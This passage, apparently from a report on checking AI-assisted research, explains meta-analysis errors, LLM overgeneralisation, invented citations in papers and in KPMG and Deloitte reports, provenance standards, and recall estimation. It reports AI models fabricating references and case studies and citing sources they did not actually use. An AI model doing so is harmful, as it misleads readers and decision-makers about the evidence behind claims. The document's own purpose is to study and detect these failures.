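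$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum w_i\,y_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

Because the formula squares the standard error, a trial with a third of the uncertainty has nine times the weight. Suppose that three invented trials have tested the same treatment, and that someone records the last standard error as 0.03 instead of 0.30:

| Trial | Effect | True standard error | Share of weight | Recorded standard error | Share of weight |
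|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 47.4% | 0.10 | 7.6% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 47.4% | 0.10 | 7.6% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.3% | 0.03 | 84.7% |

With the true figures, the weights are 100, 100 and 11.1, and the pooled effect is

$$\frac{100(0.10)+100(0.15)+11.1(0.60)}{211.1}=0.15$$

With the wrong one, the last weight becomes 1,111 and the pooled effect becomes 0.53. The result also looks more certain, because the 95% confidence interval narrows from 0.02–0.28 to 0.47–0.58. If the effects are in standard deviations, the first result is small and the second is medium by a common rule of thumb.

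Editing the discussion section would not reveal this. The three trials exist, and the citations and every effect are correct. An editor might soften "the treatment works" to "the treatment appears to work", but the number behind the claim would still be more than three times too large. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews, describes this problem when it warns that a wrong effect size can "silently corrupt" a meta-analysis. *EviStreams* (2026) adds that the damage can carry through to a clinical recommendation.

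Someone who looks at the statistics is more likely to catch the slip. Software for meta-analysis normally reports $I^2$, an estimate of how much of the variation between trials is more than chance. In this example, the slip raises it from 20% to 95%. A careful statistician should recheck the data after seeing a value that high, although a hurried team could explain it away as a difference in trial C's patients. Many teams would also switch to a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between trials and weights them more equally. With a standard version of that model (DerSimonian–Laird), the pooled effect is 0.29 with the slip and 0.16 without it, so the switch reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

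The standard error of 0.03 is easy to check. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of participants, so trial C would need about 11 times as many participants as trial A to have one that small. If the table lists similar numbers of participants for both trials, something is wrong.

Slips like this needn't be common to matter. Suppose that a meta-analysis uses two numbers from each of ten trials, and that each number has the 2.5% chance of a major error that Gartlehner and colleagues found after verification. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

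$$1-0.975^{20}\approx 40\%$$

For human-only extraction, at a rate of 2.7%, the figure is 42%. Both figures are rough, since a number from a results table may be easier or harder to extract than the average item. Most major errors would also change the pooled result less than this one does. But the risk existed long before AI, and a team that checks only the items AI extracted will miss the errors in those people extracted.

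### Overstated findings

A summary can describe a correct pooled result too broadly. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals and looked for conclusions broader than the evidence. Three of the models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, even when prompted for accuracy.

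Many of these generalisations are hard to notice because they are ordinary sentences. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which doesn't specify how many people benefit or who they are.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with human-written ones and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for containing broad generalisations. They describe the AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain them, which slightly overstates the result because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalisation, the odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives 1.21, or a probability of 55%, which is less than three times 20%.

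Asking chatbots for accuracy seems to have made them overgeneralise more. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that they were twice as likely to do so as when asked for a simple summary. The cause isn't clear. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* quotes two possible explanations for overgeneralisation in general. Models may have learned it from scientists, who also tend to generalise, or from the people who rated their answers in training and may have preferred ones that sounded widely applicable. Peters points out that many of the original articles contained no such generalisation.

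In this test, the newer models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, did worse than older ones, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the leading models of 2026. The University of Virginia's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026) says that models such as Claude Opus can write good summaries of scientific papers, but this is a remark about general quality. The audit of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues confirmed few cases of a plan or possibility presented as done or definite, but clinical notes are very different from research summaries. So the rates of 26 to 73% shouldn't be applied to current models, but there is no good evidence yet that the problem has gone away.

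### Invented references in published papers

Two large studies in 2026 counted references to works that don't exist, and their results differ enormously. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, looked for references whose titles match no existing publication. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares their study with the other one, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026):

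| | Topaz and colleagues | *LLM hallucinations in the wild* |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 2.5 million biomedical papers | About 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central |
| Method | Verify individual references that have a DOI or PubMed number | Estimate the rise in references that match no known title |
| Result | 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers | About 146,900 invented references in 2025 alone |

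Topaz and colleagues found about one invented reference in 24,000 among the 97.1 million they verified. The other study's estimate for PubMed Central, which holds much the same kind of paper, is 0.27% for 2025, or one in 370. The different periods explain only a little of this gap. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives Topaz and colleagues' rate for 2025 as one paper in 458, about twice the average for their whole sample.

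Differences in method probably explain most of the rest. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, and an invented reference may well have none, so their count is best read as a minimum. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates the invented share from the rise in references that match no known title, without classifying individual references. To use made-up figures, if 5.0% of references matched no known title before language models became common and 5.3% did so in 2025, the estimate would be 0.3%. Anything else that made references harder to match, such as more citations of software or web pages, would inflate the estimate.

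Researchers who have counted invented references agree that the problem is growing. Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and in one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. They acknowledge that some of these references come from deliberate fraud rather than careless use of AI.

Smaller studies in which people checked each case by hand give more certainty about individual references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education research and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers. The field's main conference had 3 invented references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026. One of the confirmed references had a real title and venue, but none of the listed authors had written the paper, so an automatic search for the title alone would have missed the error. In computational linguistics, a field that includes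 researchers who build language models, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them in 2025.

Researchers sometimes notice fabricated references that list them as authors. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited him, but he couldn't recognise the reference.

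All these studies count the error that is easiest to detect, and would not count a reference to a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Judging by the tests of research agents described earlier, such references are far more common in AI drafts than the error the studies count.

### Consultancy and government reports

Consultants' reports rarely go through outside review before publication, and officials and companies often act on them. In October 2025, the accounting firm KPMG published a report about how organisations use AI agents. The following June, GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, found that several of the report's case studies were false. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport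 for London all disputed what the report said about them. KPMG withdrew the report.

GPTZero also examined the report's 45 citations. EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* quotes GPTZero's finding that only five pointed accurately to real sources, while 28 had "paraphrased titles and/or fake components for a real source". The other 12 fell into neither group. Most of the faulty citations were garbled versions of something real, which fits GPTZero's suspicion that careless AI search caused the errors. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the four organisations' denials don't depend on its software.

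The false case studies did more harm than the garbled citations, because clients could have based decisions on them. An editor could have checked each case study by emailing the organisation it described. GPTZero's chief executive also warned of "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems reuse errors from a report because they trust the firm that produced it (the circular citation described earlier).

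The Australian government had a similar experience with Deloitte, which it had paid to review a system for penalising people on welfare. As the Associated Press reported in October 2025, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book attributed to one of his colleagues, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of its fee. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, says that a similar incident at Deloitte Canada followed a month later, and that Deloitte acknowledged the errors and submitted amended reports in both cases.

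The Australian department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but if the authors can delete a source without changing the conclusion it was cited to support, the conclusion was probably never based on that source, and readers still need to know what it was based on.

Editors could have caught an error in another recent report without opening its sources. According to AB magazine, EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty schemes in May 2026, after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. The report's summary put the whole market in loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, of which 30 to 50% was unused, but later pages put the unused points alone above US$200 billion. Comparing a report's numbers with one another takes little time, and a contradiction is a good reason to distrust the rest of the report.

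### What Cochrane and its partners ask of authors

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce or support reviews, published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). It allows review authors to use AI but holds them responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI. They must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. Cochrane summarises its own position by saying that authors can use AI tools if they can demonstrate that this will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

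All four organisations support RAISE, a set of recommendations whose March 2026 guidance sorts uses of AI into five categories. Authors may use some outputs directly if they acknowledge the limitations. For others, a person must check the output before use, which typically means reading all of it. For a third category, the team must test the tool within the review itself and show that it performs adequately, for example as well as people do. The remaining two categories cover outputs suitable only as a starting point or supplement, and outputs nobody should rely on.

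Testing a tool within the review is the most sensible of these requirements, because performance varies so much with the subject and the wording of the criteria. But a reliable test needs many eligible studies. If a screening tool keeps all 20 eligible studies in a pilot, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86% (the lower limit at 95% confidence, since $0.86^{20}\approx0.05$). Reviews often don't have many more than 20 eligible studies in total.

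Requiring a person to read the output has the weakness described above, because the most common errors in data extraction are missing values. *ARISMA* (2026), a stricter set of guidelines, allows AI to prioritise work but not to make final judgements on eligibility, risk of bias or synthesis. This keeps people accountable and should remove most of the irrelevant records that a tool lets through, but it may also exclude some eligible studies. In the otto-SR test, people rejected about 18% of the eligible studies, compared with 3% for the system. Under *ARISMA*, teams should also log every exclusion that AI proposed and every human override, and they could at least use the log to see whose decisions were better.

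Much of the favourable evidence, including that for otto-SR, comes from people who built the tools. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, notes that Cochrane raised this concern when it announced its own trial, CESAR. The trial borrows a design from drug research in which several treatments share one control group, and researchers add or drop treatments as results come in. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and is testing them in reviews that its authors are currently writing. It expected results in the latter part of 2026.

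## Recording where each claim came from

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what people and software have done to it since. In the Birmingham case, part of that record was lost when an officer's notes were discarded. Agents should make the record easier to keep, since every search and draft already passes through software that could save it. But the editor usually gets only a link at the end of a sentence, which doesn't show what happened to the claim between the source page and the draft.

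A useful record holds the query, the time, the address of the source, a saved copy, the exact passage, every rewording, the model and version that produced it, and every human change. The saved copy matters because web pages change and disappear. The exact passage matters because an editor will check one sentence far more readily than a 60-page evaluation. The model's version matters because a team that learns one model tends to invent costs will want to find every sentence that model wrote.

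The software should save these details as it works. A model asked afterwards where it found a fact can produce a plausible but wrong address or title, as happened in several tests described earlier.

### One claim in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a sentence. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, bears some responsibility for an activity. Here is the record for one claim about Ellersby's invented bus trial:

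| What to record | Entry | Type and name in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Query and time | "Ellersby free bus trial ridership", 3 March 2026, 10:02 | Activity `search` |
| Address and saved copy | The evaluation's web address, and the PDF as it was at 10:03 | Entity `copy` |
| Exact passage | Page 14: "Ridership rose by 30% on the three routes where the town also doubled the number of buses, and by 4% on the others." | Entity `passage` |
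| First wording | "Ridership rose by 30% on three routes." | Entity `claim1` |
| Drafting | The prompt, and the time, 10:06 | Activity `write` |
| Model | Its name and exact version | Agent `model` |
| Edited wording | "Free fares drove a 30% rise in ridership." | Entity `claim2` |
| Human change | 5 March 2026, 15:20 | Activity `edit` |
| Person | The editor's name | Agent `editor` |

The links between these items are short statements in PROV's own notation, in which a dash stands for a detail left out:

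```
wasGeneratedBy(copy, search, 2026-03-03T10:03:00)
wasDerivedFrom(passage, copy, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])

used(write, passage, 2026-03-03T10:06:00)
wasGeneratedBy(claim1, write, -)
wasDerivedFrom(claim1, passage)
wasAssociatedWith(write, model)

used(edit, claim1, 2026-03-05T15:20:00)
wasGeneratedBy(claim2, edit, -)
wasDerivedFrom(claim2, claim1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAssociatedWith(edit, editor)
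```

Anyone who doubts the published sentence can follow the links back from `claim2` to the passage on page 14 and find the extra buses. The record has no line `used(edit, passage, …)`, which would appear if the editor had opened the passage. So as far as anyone can tell, she worked from the model's sentence alone and made a framing edit.

The saved copy has its own entry because PROV treats a page that changes as a different entity. W3C gives the example of the BBC News home page, which contained a story on 3 April 2012 that was gone the next day. Both versions have the same address, so the address alone can't distinguish them.

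### What existing standards cover

PROV can describe a single claim only if a team treats each claim as an entity. Most other standards describe something larger.

C2PA is the best-known technical standard for recording the history of photographs, videos and other media files. It defines statements about a file, such as who created it, on what device, and who edited it and how. Software binds these statements into a signed package called a manifest. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust in a manifest depends on who signed it. A valid signature on a news article could therefore show that a particular newspaper issued it and that nobody has altered it since. That would help against forgeries, but the signature would still be valid if the article contained an invented quotation.

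C2PA now covers text as well as media files. Its version 2.4 defines three ways to embed a manifest in text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* explains one of them, which stores the manifest in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. But the manifest still normally describes the whole document.

PRISMA-S, a 2021 checklist of 16 items, covers how systematic reviewers should report their searches. They should name every database, reproduce each search strategy exactly as they ran it, and give the dates and the number of records found. Someone else can then repeat the search and notice a bad query, but the checklist doesn't cover how the reviewers got from a study they found to a sentence in the discussion.

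The citation features of AI systems come closest to recording a source for each claim. By 2025, the developer interfaces of OpenAI and Google marked which part of an answer each web link belonged to. Anthropic's Citations feature, introduced that January, also returned the exact passage from documents the developer had supplied. This guarantees that the passage exists, but not that it supports the sentence. All these features record positions in the answer as the model delivered it, so once somebody pastes the text into a word processor and starts cutting, the positions no longer match the text.

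| Standard or feature | What it describes | Does it reach the single claim? |
|---|---|---|
| PROV | Anything the team defines as an entity | Yes, if the team records each claim |
| C2PA | A file and its edits | Not normally |
| PRISMA-S | A literature search | No |
| Citation features of AI systems | A stretch of the answer and its page or passage | Yes, until somebody edits the text |

ICD 206, the American directive on sourcing in intelligence reports, also ties sources to judgements, but it doesn't cover each rewording in between. A team that wants a record of every step has to build it itself, probably by saving the passages from the AI system's output and giving every sentence an identifier that stays with it through editing.

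### Whether the model used the source it cites

Even a complete chain can mislead readers about why a model wrote a sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if its source supports the statement. For it to be faithful, the model must also have retrieved the source and been influenced by it when writing the statement. A model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write this, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the document didn't influence the answer. The researchers call this post-rationalisation.

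Some systems work this way by design. They write the answer first and then search for sources to attach to it, so the citations can't show what the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues tested a system with a better chance of being faithful, in which Command R+, a model that its maker Cohere had trained to cite documents, saw five passages from Wikipedia before it answered. They took short phrases that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one, without any context, to the end of another document. Then they asked the same question again. In 63 to 70% of cases the model made the same statement as before, and they counted how often it now cited the altered document for it:

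| Document with the added phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A bare phrase isn't evidence, so a model that cites it seems to be matching words. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which goes further than their test supports. The test measures how often the model cited a planted phrase, and most ordinary documents don't contain one. A relevant article about penguins with "Emperor penguin" added at the end might also mislead a careful human reader. Still, the 12% rate for random documents is hard to dismiss. The test covered only one model, which is now old.

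A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the model would still write the sentence. If $r$ is the sentence, $C$ everything the model has in front of it and $E$ the cited passage, the influence of the passage is

$$\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

where $C\setminus E$ is the same material without the passage. If removing it makes the sentence 20 times less probable, the score is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). If the sentence stays as probable as before, the score is zero and the model presumably had the fact from elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues used this score in 2025, along with a second one for whether the passage suffices on its own, to train a small open model to cite better. Their method, SelfCite, raised a standard measure of citation quality by up to 5.3 points. That measure is about support, so training a model to cite what it used apparently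 also made its citations more accurate.

If five news articles repeat the same press release, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the score makes it look as if the model ignored each one. The test also needs the model's internal probabilities, which users of commercial research agents don't normally get.

Newer systems show some sign of the problem. Hirsch and colleagues found a sentence about Japanese consumers in AI-Q's output that the model had probably written partly from memory, even though the cited page supported those parts.

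If a model makes a claim before finding a source that supports it, the order matters little for a single fact, because an editor can publish a supported sentence however the model arrived at it. The order matters more for conclusions. A model that settles on an answer before reading will tend to cite whatever agrees with it, and the evidence file then looks like the basis for a conclusion the model had already reached.

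W3C's PROV standard distinguishes "used" from "was derived from", with the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. She used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, software can reliably log that the model received a passage, but the line `wasDerivedFrom(claim1, passage)` is an inference. The record should mark it as one until somebody has compared the claim with the passage.

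### What editing does to the record

The editor changed "ridership rose by 30% on three routes" to "free fares drove a 30% rise in ridership" and left the citation in place. The source supports only the original sentence, because the new one names a cause and drops the limit to three routes, but nothing in an ordinary document shows this.

Merging sentences can do the same damage without changing a single fact. Suppose that the draft has two accurate statements:

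> Ridership rose by 30% on three routes. In May, the council extended the trial.

The first cites the evaluation and the second the council's minutes. The editor finds this choppy and writes:

> Because ridership rose by 30% on three routes, the council extended the trial in May.

Both citations are now at the end of the sentence, and each supports its half. But the sentence also makes a third claim, about the council's reasons, that neither source contains. The minutes might show a different reason, such as a grant that had to be spent by June. If the record only carried over both links, the new sentence would look better supported than either of the old ones. The record has to list all three claims separately and leave the source for "because" empty.

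The remedy is to attach each check to the exact wording that somebody checked. In PROV, the result of a check can be an entity of its own, `check1`, which covers `claim1` and `passage`. An edit that changes the meaning ends its validity:

```
wasInvalidatedBy(check1, edit, 2026-03-05T15:20:00)
```

The sentence then goes back on the list of things to verify. The same should happen if the source changes, such as when a journal retracts the paper.

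If every moved comma triggers a recheck, editors will soon learn to ignore the warnings. It would be reasonable to recheck a claim only when an edit changes a number, name, quotation, condition, causal verb or hedge, or merges sentences with different sources. At three minutes per claim, rechecking a whole report of 200 claims takes ten hours. If only 15 claims had edits that affected their meaning, rechecking those takes 45 minutes.

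### Spreading one correction

If the evaluators withdraw their 30% figure, a team can also use the record to follow the links forward from the saved copy to every claim that relied on it. An experiment by researchers at the engineering company Bosch shows that doing this without good links is riskier.

*Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAID, a system that helps experts correct collections of short AI-written descriptions. One company's collection explains the names of semiconductor tests, which engineers assemble from shorthand symbols. If an expert changes the meaning of the symbol GLS1 from "glass layer 1" to "high-precision glass layer", the description of every test with GLS1 in its name may need the same correction. RAID's agent, which runs on GPT-5 mini, infers what the expert meant, searches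 for the affected entries and drafts new descriptions, which the expert can then accept or reject.

For a test on public data, the researchers used RxTerms, an American list of drug names. One model wrote descriptions of the ingredients, and another planted errors in 240 of them. The researchers then gave the agent the correction of each error as if an expert had made it. Of these corrections, 160 changed the meaning and should have spread to other entries, while 80 changed only the wording. The agent classified all but one correctly. This is encouraging for using software to decide which edits need a recheck, though real edits are messier than planted ones.

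The agent then carried out 159 of the meaning-changing corrections and found every entry that needed them. But six of the corrections also matched 139 entries for different drugs. Correcting tretinoin brought up 43 entries for isotretinoin. Correcting rutin, a plant compound, brought up the cancer drugs ibrutinib, zanubrutinib and acalabrutinib, whose names contain "rutin". The agent then rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct. Its last step, deciding whether an entry needed the change, protected every wrongly matched entry in only one of the six cases.

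The search had an average precision of 98.6%, yet 115 entries were damaged. The average is high because it counts every correction equally, and most corrections caused no false matches.

Guo and colleagues attribute all 139 false matches to names that contain other names, and suggest better retrieval, but that explanation doesn't quite fit their own list. "Dextroamphetamine" is not part of "lisdexamfetamine", which accounts for 28 of the matches, nor is "tetrabenazine" part of "valbenazine". The agent seems to have searched more loosely than that, so forbidding partial matches may not be enough. The researchers scored the results using the benchmark's existing table of which ingredient belongs to which entry. An agent that had followed that table instead of searching the text would have made none of these mistakes.

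In normal use an expert has to approve the rewrites, but nobody reviewed them in this test. It is uncertain whether an expert would have stopped them. Four semiconductor experts who tried the system on Bosch's own data were fairly satisfied with it, but they worried about how far a change would reach and found it slow to review proposals one by one, even when the proposals were right. Someone who had to approve 43 plausible descriptions of isotretinoin might not read them all.

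In a report about Ellersby, the equivalent mistake would be to correct every sentence that a text search finds for "30%", including one about the share of drivers over sixty. Following links avoids this, but it misses sentences whose withdrawn figure came from a newspaper, unless someone has traced the newspaper's figure to the evaluation. It seems best to let software change only the sentences it finds through links, and to use text search only to suggest others for a person to check.

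### False sources and unread records

The 30% figure can be wrong even when its record is complete and accurate at every step, for example if faulty ticket machines in Ellersby counted some passengers twice. The team can use the record only to identify which measurement to doubt. A record of claims also omits evidence that never produced a claim, unless it lists the sources that the agent found and rejected.

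Records can also be wrong. Software can log an address correctly, but if a model writes the reason for a step, somebody may need to check that entry like any other AI-written text. PROV allows for this with bundles, which let a record have its own provenance, including who or what wrote it.

The more common failure will be that nobody reads the record. The research logs that people reviewed for Zhan and colleagues averaged about 440 items each, and few editors have an afternoon to read that many. The click data described earlier show that most people don't open a reference even when it is one click away. A record that people have to read from start to finish won't prevent many errors. It is more likely to help if the source passage appears next to the sentence as the editor works, and if the software shows her only the claims whose wording has changed since the last check.

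### The EU's labelling rule

European law now gives some publishers a reason to keep evidence of their checking. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers deployers, meaning the organisations or people who use an AI system professionally. If they use one to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, they have to disclose it. They don't have to if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (There is a separate exception for law enforcement.)

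The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines' content on 20 July, just 13 days earlier, and they were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the Commission's page described them as adopted and offered them in every official EU language except Romanian.

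The European Commission's guidelines (2026) set a higher standard for human review than the law's wording might suggest. They define it as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge, and require at least fact-checking. Correcting spelling and grammar doesn't count, nor does automated review or quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content. Editing the framing without checking any facts would therefore probably not qualify, however many sentences changed. The responsible person or organisation must also be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information.

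According to the law firm Reed Smith, publishers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have assessed as adequate. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. This allowance is understandable, since regulators should be wary of telling newspapers how to edit, but existing procedures let the false Poilievre quotation through at The New York Times.

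Neither the label nor its absence shows whether a text is accurate. According to the code, disclosure informs people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The European Commission (2026) also uses "provenance information" in the code to mean a record of how an AI system made or changed the content, not the evidence behind each statement. An unlabelled article may have been written by a person, written by AI and checked carefully, or written by AI and checked badly by a publisher who believes the check was careful.

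The rule also does not cover much of the work described so far. Text that stays within an organisation or a small closed group is not "published", so the rule does not apply to an internal intelligence assessment or a consultant's advice to a client. A journalist who writes every sentence herself from an agent's notes probably has nothing to disclose either, even though errors in the notes can still reach her readers.

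If someone uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after editorial sign-off, the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated, and any substantive change voids the exception. AI edits can introduce errors, as in Rosenbaum's theory that AI "fixed" quotations in his book during editing. A publisher who runs a final AI polish over a checked article has to check it again or label it, and needs a timestamped record to know whether the check or the AI edit came last.

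## Testing whether the search missed evidence

A provenance record covers only the evidence that somebody found. If the agent's search missed the trial in Ellersby's neighboring town, where ridership didn't rise, the draft reads as it would if that trial had never happened.

To find evidence that the search missed, an editor needs information from outside the draft, which can come from people who already know some of the literature, the items that the agent rejected, or a second search. In *How much searching is enough?*, Booth (2010) identified eight ways to judge whether a search has gone far enough and found little research evaluating any of them.

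*Modular literature review*, a paper about a method for reviewing health research, reports one such check. The reviewers ran 29 extra searches, which produced 25 records. Most were ineligible or could have been found without these searches, but the review would probably have missed four relevant ones. A screener had wrongly rejected one. Another didn't mention its control group, and a third gave the relevant outcomes in the full article but not in the abstract. The fourth described a study still in progress, and the reviewers could not explain why the search had missed it. They also asked outside experts for missing studies, but the review already included everything the experts suggested.

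### Known sources

In the simplest test, someone uses an expert's advice or the references of an earlier review to list, before the search begins, sources that any good search on the question must find. They hide the list from the agent, which could otherwise look up the items directly, and afterwards count how many it found.

If the agent found 17 of the 20 items, the estimated search recall is 85%. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, which is too wide to confirm that a search was good, though a low score can still reveal a bad one. Counting the items left after each step is more useful. If the search results contain 17 of the items, the evidence file 14 and the draft 12, then the queries missed three, selection dropped three and writing dropped two. Each of these losses needs a different fix.

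The estimate will usually be too high, because the sources people can name in advance tend to be famous and easy to find. The list should therefore include some obscure sources, such as a local report, a paper in another language or a study with an unwelcome result.

In *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews*, Heinen, Goossen and Lunny ran a much larger version with 2,276 known reviews. Searching MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, and then checking reference lists found 95.5% of them. Adding Epistemonikos, a database of systematic reviews, raised this to 98.1%. Of the 44 reviews still missing, 34 were in journals from China. A team studying a treatment used mostly in China could therefore have much lower recall than 98.1%, so it matters which items a search missed as well as how many.

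### A sample of the rejected items

Suppose that an agent working on a larger question keeps 300 relevant sources and rejects 9,600 items. A person draws 300 of the rejected items at random, reads them and finds that 2 are relevant. The estimates of missed sources and search recall are

$$\frac{2}{300}\times9{,}600=64\qquad\qquad\frac{300}{300+64}\approx82\%$$

With only two cases, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to about 230 missed sources, which corresponds to a recall of 97% to 57%.

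Even if the sample had contained no relevant items, the agent could still have missed some. If a share $p$ of the rejected items is relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is about $(1-p)^{300}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 1%. One per cent of the 9,600 rejected items is 96 missed sources, so recall could be as low as $300/396$, or 76%.

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) points out that recall depends on how many items were rejected, as well as on the percentage of them that are relevant. A low percentage is therefore easily mistaken for high recall. If the agent had rejected only 960 items, finding 2 relevant ones in a sample of 300 would imply about 6 missed sources and a recall of 98%.

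In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents from its own files, and the other side can't see what was left out. Lawyers call a test for relevant documents that were missed an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the documents that the search had not returned or that reviewers had set aside. The defendants offered only to discuss further steps if the other side reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing, which would have required people who had never seen the files to notice the gap.

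The test works only if the person reading the sample judges it correctly. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn about assessors who know how somebody has already classified a document. They compare these assessors to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. To avoid giving the reader such cues, a team can mix some kept sources into the sample without revealing which ones were kept.

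Mixing kept sources into the sample of rejects also tests whether the kept sources are relevant. *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document searches, warns that sampling only the rejects can inflate the recall estimate. If the reader's judgements imply that only half of the agent's 300 kept sources are relevant, the estimate drops from 82% to 70%.

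A larger problem with using the test on web research is that nobody can list the pages an agent's queries failed to return, whereas in a lawsuit the pile includes every document in a company's files that the search terms missed. The 82% therefore measures how well the agent selected from its search results, and it equals search recall only if those results contained every relevant source.

The recall rates of successive steps multiply. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, software with 80% and human review with 75%, which together find 42% of the relevant documents. If, judging by the known sources, the agent's queries returned 85% of the relevant material and selection kept 82% of that, overall search recall is about 70%.

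### Two searches compared

With a second search, you can estimate how many sources both searches missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to 1896, when Petersen used it to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

Suppose that one search finds 60 relevant sources, another finds 50, and 40 are in both. The second search found two-thirds of the first one's sources. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 50 sources are two-thirds of the total, which must be 75:

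$$N\approx\frac{N_A\,N_B}{N_{AB}}=\frac{60\times50}{40}=75$$

The searches found 70 different sources between them, so both missed about 5. Webster and Kemp also derive an exact average under standard assumptions, which gives a slightly higher figure:

$$\frac{(N_A-N_{AB}+1)(N_B-N_{AB}+1)}{N_{AB}-2}=\frac{21\times11}{38}\approx6$$

The standard deviation is about 3.5, so the true number could easily be 2 or 10. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* applied the method to a 40-article review of trauma care and estimated that the review had missed 3 articles, with a range from 0 to 6. More complicated versions of the method can give very different estimates. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one statistical model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127.

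The estimate assumes that every source is equally easy to find and that finding a source in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. The second assumption fails when two AI models use the same search index. Suppose 100 relevant sources exist but the index contains only 75. The models find 60 and 50, with 40 in common, so the estimate is again 75. This is right for the index, but the searches have missed 30 sources instead of 5, and their combined recall is 70% instead of 93%.

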